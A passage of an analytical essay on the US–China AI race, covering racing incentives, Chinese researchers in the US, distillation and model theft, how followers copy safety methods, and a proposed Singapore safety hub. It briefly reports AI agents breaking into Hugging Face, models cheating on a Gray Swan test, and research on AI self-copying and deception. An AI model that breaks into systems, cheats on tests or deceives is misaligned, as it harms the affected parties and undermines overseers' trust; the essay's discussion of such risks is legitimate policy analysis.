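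The two would also disagree about hurrying. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI X-risk concerns* observes that people who mainly fear misuse, and who think they are more ethical than their rivals, have good reason to race, while people who mainly fear accidents have good reason not to. Suppose that hurrying would raise the American chance of being first from 80 to 90 per cent, with China making up the rest. The average chance of tolerable government would rise from 0.56 to 0.58. Hurrying would then be worth it only if it reduced the chance of obedience by less than about 3.4 per cent in relative terms, which is about three percentage points for the optimist and about a third of a point for the pessimist.

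A pessimist might even prefer China. *China won't win the AI race* considers the idea that a party obsessed with keeping power will see a superintelligence as a rival and watch it closely. Distrusting the party with an obedient system might then be a reason to trust it more to stop a disobedient one. If this watchfulness adds six percentage points to the chance of obedience in China, the pessimist's estimate puts China slightly ahead (0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064, against 0.060). With the same increase, the optimist's estimate still puts the United States far ahead (0.54 against 0.384).

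The six points are a guess, and there are reasons to doubt they exist. When a LessWrong commenter suggested that autocrats would be more cautious, GeneSmith answered that the Soviet Union took large risks with its biological weapons programme during the Cold War. A government that fears rivals at home usually fears foreign ones too, and may decide the foreign ones are more urgent.

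## Do people, models and safety methods stay within one country?

Comparing an American superintelligence with a Chinese one makes sense only if the system belongs to one country. Each leading company has a home government, but its researchers, training data, money and chips often come from other countries. Safety methods can cross borders too, and the original argument fails if a Chinese or Japanese developer can adopt the best American methods in time.

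### Researchers

When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, he named 11 researchers joining it. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven came from China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

Meta's list is less unusual than it sounds. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, studied 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. Judging origin roughly by the country of each person's first degree, it found that 27 per cent of those working at US institutions came from China and 31 per cent from the United States. For 2022, KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the institute's figure for China as 38 per cent. Qian puts it at 35.7 per cent in 2025. The small fall could just reflect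 a different way of choosing the top researchers.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up where the 100 Chinese researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample had gone. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were in other countries. With a sample this small, the true share of such researchers who stayed could be from about 79 to 92 per cent, but even the low end rules out a mass return.

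But the ten who went to China were unusually important. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot in 2023 after finishing a PhD at Carnegie Mellon. Somebody who wants to keep American know-how in America therefore still has reason to worry, even if the rate of return is low.

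The 87 per cent figure also excludes anyone who arrived after 2019 or never came. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top authors at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent. More Chinese students now seem to stay in China from the start. By 2025, Tsinghua University had more authors at NeurIPS than any other institution, with Google second.

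How this affects the original argument depends on where careful habits come from. People seem more likely to pick up the habits of their employers than those of the country they grew up in. OpenAI, Google and xAI hire from much the same international pool, yet their models' cheating rates in Gray Swan's test ranged from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent. If people did absorb careful habits from the country they grew up in, American laboratories would already be partly Chinese in this respect, and the gap between the countries would be small.

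A secret national project to build superintelligence would also lose many top researchers if the US government admitted only people born in America. More than a third of the country's best researchers were born in China, and some of those excluded would probably go to work for a rival.

### Models

An AI model's capabilities can spread to another country even if its developers stay where they are, because a developer elsewhere can train a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China now argues that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

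Distillation probably copies ability better than safety. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up some of Claude's caution, but the company doing the copying chooses which answers to use, and it wants the useful ones. The company also doesn't get the separate programs that screen Claude's users, or whatever Anthropic learned from tests it didn't publish. But a company that only copies will always be second, so distillation affects the size of the American lead more than it affects who finishes first.

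Theft of a model would be a much bigger change. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fit on a single large drive, and a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in about six hours ($2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 8 / 10^9 \approx 22{,}400$ seconds). Moonshot gives those parameters away, but a secret American model of the same size would be just as easy to move. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model this way.

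A government that stole a nearly superintelligent model would have it without the people who knew its flaws. The theft would immediately erase the American lead, although American companies would still have more chips to run and improve the model. This is a serious problem for the idea of using a lead to do safety work, because a company that stops for six months to test a dangerous model also gives spies six more months to steal it.

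Models move legally in the other direction, from China to the United States. About 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese ones, the Trivium China Podcast reports. Many American start-ups build on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen because they are good and cheap. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute* points out.

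It's hard to give a nationality to a Chinese model that a company in San Francisco has retrained, but the first superintelligence is unlikely to be built from another developer's published model, because the best open-weight models are months behind the best private ones. In the 70 per cent figure, a student's weekend experiment also counts as much as a major product. Open-weight models matter mainly because they spread dangerous abilities to countries that had no part in building them.

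Chinese officials may underestimate the risk that a dangerous open-weight model would survive outside China. Labenz, who visited in July, thinks they are comfortable with open weights partly because they could make cloud companies remove such a model and trace anyone still running it through their electricity use. The Straits Times similarly imagines Beijing dealing with a rogue AI by shutting it down and cutting off the internet. That might work inside China, but no other government has the same control, so copies elsewhere would survive.

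Beijing introduced export controls on AI this autumn, but Concordia AI wrote in its 29 October newsletter that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight models. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change the government's mind about them.

### Money and chips

The Japanese company SoftBank is the clearest case of a company in one country funding a project in another. By the end of 2025 it owned roughly 11 per cent of OpenAI and had invested about $30 billion in it, nearly five times what the Japanese government plans to spend over five years on a domestic model. In January 2025 SoftBank and OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of data centres in the United States, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. SoftBank took responsibility for financing the data centres and OpenAI for running them.

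SoftBank's investment doesn't give Japan control of OpenAI's work. SoftBank can expect a share of the profits and can expect OpenAI's managers to listen to it, but OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board, and the US government can regulate the company in ways that the Japanese government can't. In effect, Japanese savings have made the United States more likely to build superintelligence first. They have also put pressure on OpenAI to earn a return, which is more likely to make it hurry than to make it careful.

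Chips can be abroad as well. OpenAI and its partners are building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in South-East Asia. If a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, the Malaysian and Chinese authorities could stop the work. The data centre's owner could also stop it by cancelling the contract, and the US government could threaten the owner with penalties. More governments could therefore interrupt a dangerous training run there than in Beijing. But they would have to know it was dangerous, and the data centre's owner can see how much power a customer uses without knowing what the model is doing.

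It is still reasonable to describe each leading project as belonging to one country. Anthropic's managers, most of its staff and the government best able to command it are in the United States, and DeepSeek's are in China. Foreign researchers and investors help build the systems, but they don't decide whether to launch them.

### Can a follower copy safety?

Chinese researchers follow Western safety research closely. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months before May 2024, and the figure has since risen to 50 or 60. According to the show notes from The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz found that many of them have a close Western counterpart. For example, a Chinese paper on whether AI systems can copy themselves resembles work by Palisade Research, and a Chinese test called DeceptionBench resembles Apollo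 Research's studies of deception. When Tsinghua opened its safety hub in July, the speakers' slides showed the logos of five Western safety organisations whose work they were building on.

One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and writes a report on them. Labenz knew of hardly anything similar that follows Chinese discussions for Americans. He also saw a Chinese talk about confining a model's dangerous knowledge to parts that its developer could switch off. Anthropic and the firm AE Studio had published a very similar idea that month, and he thinks the Chinese researchers developed theirs independently.

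Countries do some safety work together. Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers for the international report by Bengio and colleagues, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to it. In March, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed that countries recognise the results of one another's safety tests, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Countries would first have to agree on what to test, and that agreement might do more to spread good methods than the recognition itself.

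A published method is only the start, however. The fraction $m$ of a safety gap that a follower closes by copying can be broken into three parts:

$$m = p \times w \times t$$

Here $p$ is the share of the leader's safety methods that the follower can learn about, $w$ is the share of those it is willing to use, and $t$ is the share of those it has the time, staff and chips to apply. With $p = 0.8$ and the other two at 0.5, copying closes a fifth of the gap. If the follower becomes more willing and $w$ rises to 0.9, copying closes 36 per cent of the gap. In the earlier invented example, where the gap is nine percentage points without any copying, it would shrink to 7.2 points in the first case and 5.8 in the second.

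The Chinese papers are good evidence that $p$ is high, at least for methods that Western researchers publish. They are much weaker evidence about the other two, because they were mostly written by professors, who don't decide what Zhipu or Moonshot does before a launch. Concordia AI reported in May that, across the models it monitors, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. So developers may be slowest to adopt the methods that matter most for superintelligence.

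Companies can copy a simple precaution fairly quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and by early September Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. If Zhipu got the idea from Anthropic, which nobody has shown, copying it took about five months. Training a team to look for hidden goals inside a model would take much longer.

A Japanese developer could probably copy safety methods more easily than a Chinese one could. Japan's safety institute already works with the American and British institutes, and American companies would have less reason to keep methods from an ally. But Japan has so few specialists that $t$ might be low anyway.

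### Will they want to?

Developers' willingness to copy safety methods depends partly on whether they believe the danger is real, and the main Western arguments for this have reached a large Chinese audience. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, collected 61 Chinese articles and posts about four long Western essays on superintelligence. *AI 2027* and an essay Amodei published in January each had more than 20 write-ups and probably over a million readers in total. About 85 per cent of the 61 pieces took no position on the essay's claims, and the coverage was mostly serious and sympathetic.

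Chinese editors often left out the politics. Only 43 per cent of the pieces mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The financial publisher Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these choices, not the government. The cuts may have helped the safety argument, since readers got the warning about losing control without being told that their ruling party was a threat.

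The mood among some developers has soured since Duff published in May. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that Chinese AI researchers, who know the American AI community better than almost anyone else in China, are starting to conclude that it is driven by hostility to their country. Online commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist". A researcher who feels this way can still use Anthropic's published methods, but is less likely to believe Anthropic when it says that a method is necessary and worth a delay.

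On 16 November, an article in the Chinese Communist Party's journal Qiushi warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative Chinese source, but notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy. His own impression is that Chinese companies have come to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they might copy safeguards against hackers but ignore methods designed for a system cleverer than its builders.

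China's government already plans for some of the risks that led Western companies to write safety policies. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that the country's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and that an official safety framework mentions AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or spreads copies of itself.

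Governments have been slower than researchers to exchange ideas, and each government has at times been the reluctant one. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unreceptive when American officials first proposed talks on AI safety, but later decided it had little to lose. The Trump administration then mocked the subject until the spring of 2026, when it changed its mind because of Anthropic's Mythos.

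### Exporting the movement

The Western way of promoting AI safety may not work in China, even if the safety methods do. In the West, AI safety grew through online forums, student groups, charities and people who wanted to do as much good as possible. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a 2023 post, complained that Chinese members of this movement had tried for more than five years to build a field and that none existed. It said many Chinese people found the wish to change the world childish, and that offering technical jobs to skilled researchers who had recently been laid off would work better.

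The post predicted that five more years of the same would achieve nothing, which was too pessimistic about China. Three years later, China has a safety field, with dozens of papers a month and a hub at Tsinghua. But the field grew in universities, among professors who, as far as Labenz could tell, don't casually discuss their own estimates of the chance of doom, so the post was probably right about the method.

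alkjash (2026), in *On Social Reality in China*, suggests some reasons why the usual message might fail. People worry more about losing face, assume that others are out to get them, and remember a century of humiliation by foreign powers. A warning from a richer rival can then sound like a trick to keep China weak. The writer left China at the age of four and describes the essay as intuition and anecdote, but Beijing's reaction to Amodei's proposal fits the last point rather well.

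Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that in the late 2000s Chinese leaders came to see climate change as a real danger to China, not just a foreign complaint. He doesn't think energy security fully explains what they did next, because China has plenty of coal and is still trying to move away from it. He wants AI safety to become a domestic priority in China in the same way.

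The comparison with climate policy is more encouraging about beliefs than about incentives. China's climate policy helped it dominate the markets for solar panels and electric cars, but a company that delays a model for safety testing gets no comparable reward. The change also took years, and superintelligence might be built sooner than that.

Foreigners who try to speed up AI safety work in China could set it back. If American donors funded Chinese safety groups and think tanks, the Chinese government might see a foreign influence operation in a field it considers vital, and crack down on all AI safety work. Western researchers can help more safely by publishing their methods, translating them and hosting visitors.

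### A hub in Singapore

Another possibility is to build up safety work in Asia but outside China. In 2020, a writer who was worried about AI risk posted a rough estimate of what this might achieve. If Singapore became a thriving centre for reducing AI risk, the writer guessed, the risk would fall by 16 per cent. The calculation covers "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and uses three possible futures:

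| Future | Chance | Fall in risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI comes first, or mainly, from Asia | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| It doesn't, but Asian awareness of the risk proves necessary | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| What Asia thinks makes no direct difference | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

The estimate is about making the outcome safer wherever the first system appears, rather than changing which country is first. Singapore looked promising because its people speak English and the American and Chinese governments both respect its government. Thousands of Chinese officials visit to learn from it. A hub there could employ people who can't get American or British visas, and a Singaporean government convinced of AI risk might persuade larger governments or help negotiate a treaty. At the time, Singaporeans who worried about AI risk mostly moved to California or Britain.

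The total depends little on the 20 per cent chance for Asia, because most of the supposed benefit comes from futures in which Asia isn't first. If the other two futures stayed equally likely, lowering that chance to 14 per cent, close to the combined chance for China and Japan today, would reduce the total only to about 15 per cent. Lowering it to zero would reduce the total to 12.5 per cent.

The weakest assumption is the size of the hub's effect, especially the 30 per cent. An Asian first developer would almost certainly be Chinese, so a group of researchers in Singapore would have to change what a company did in Beijing or Hangzhou enough to prevent nearly a third of the disasters that would otherwise happen. Chinese companies haven't even published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. The writer admitted to being extremely unconfident, and said a better estimate would compare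 having a hub sooner with having one later or never.

Singapore has since gained an AI safety hub, and in 2025 researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed there on a list of priorities for safety research. Speakers at the Tsinghua launch mentioned the Singapore hub among those they knew of worldwide. So Chinese researchers pay some attention to it, but there is no sign yet that it has changed how any company prepares a launch.

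Still, the hub could reduce risk as much as changing who is first, even if its effects were much smaller than estimated. In the invented example at the start, the chance of an unsafe transition was 22.4 per cent. The hub's estimated 16 per cent cut would lower that by 3.6 percentage points, while moving ten points of the chance of being first from China to the United States lowered it by one. The hub would match that shift if its effects were 28 per cent as large as the writer guessed. If they were a tenth as large, it would do about a third as much as the shift, probably for far less money, and it would give neither country a new reason to hurry.
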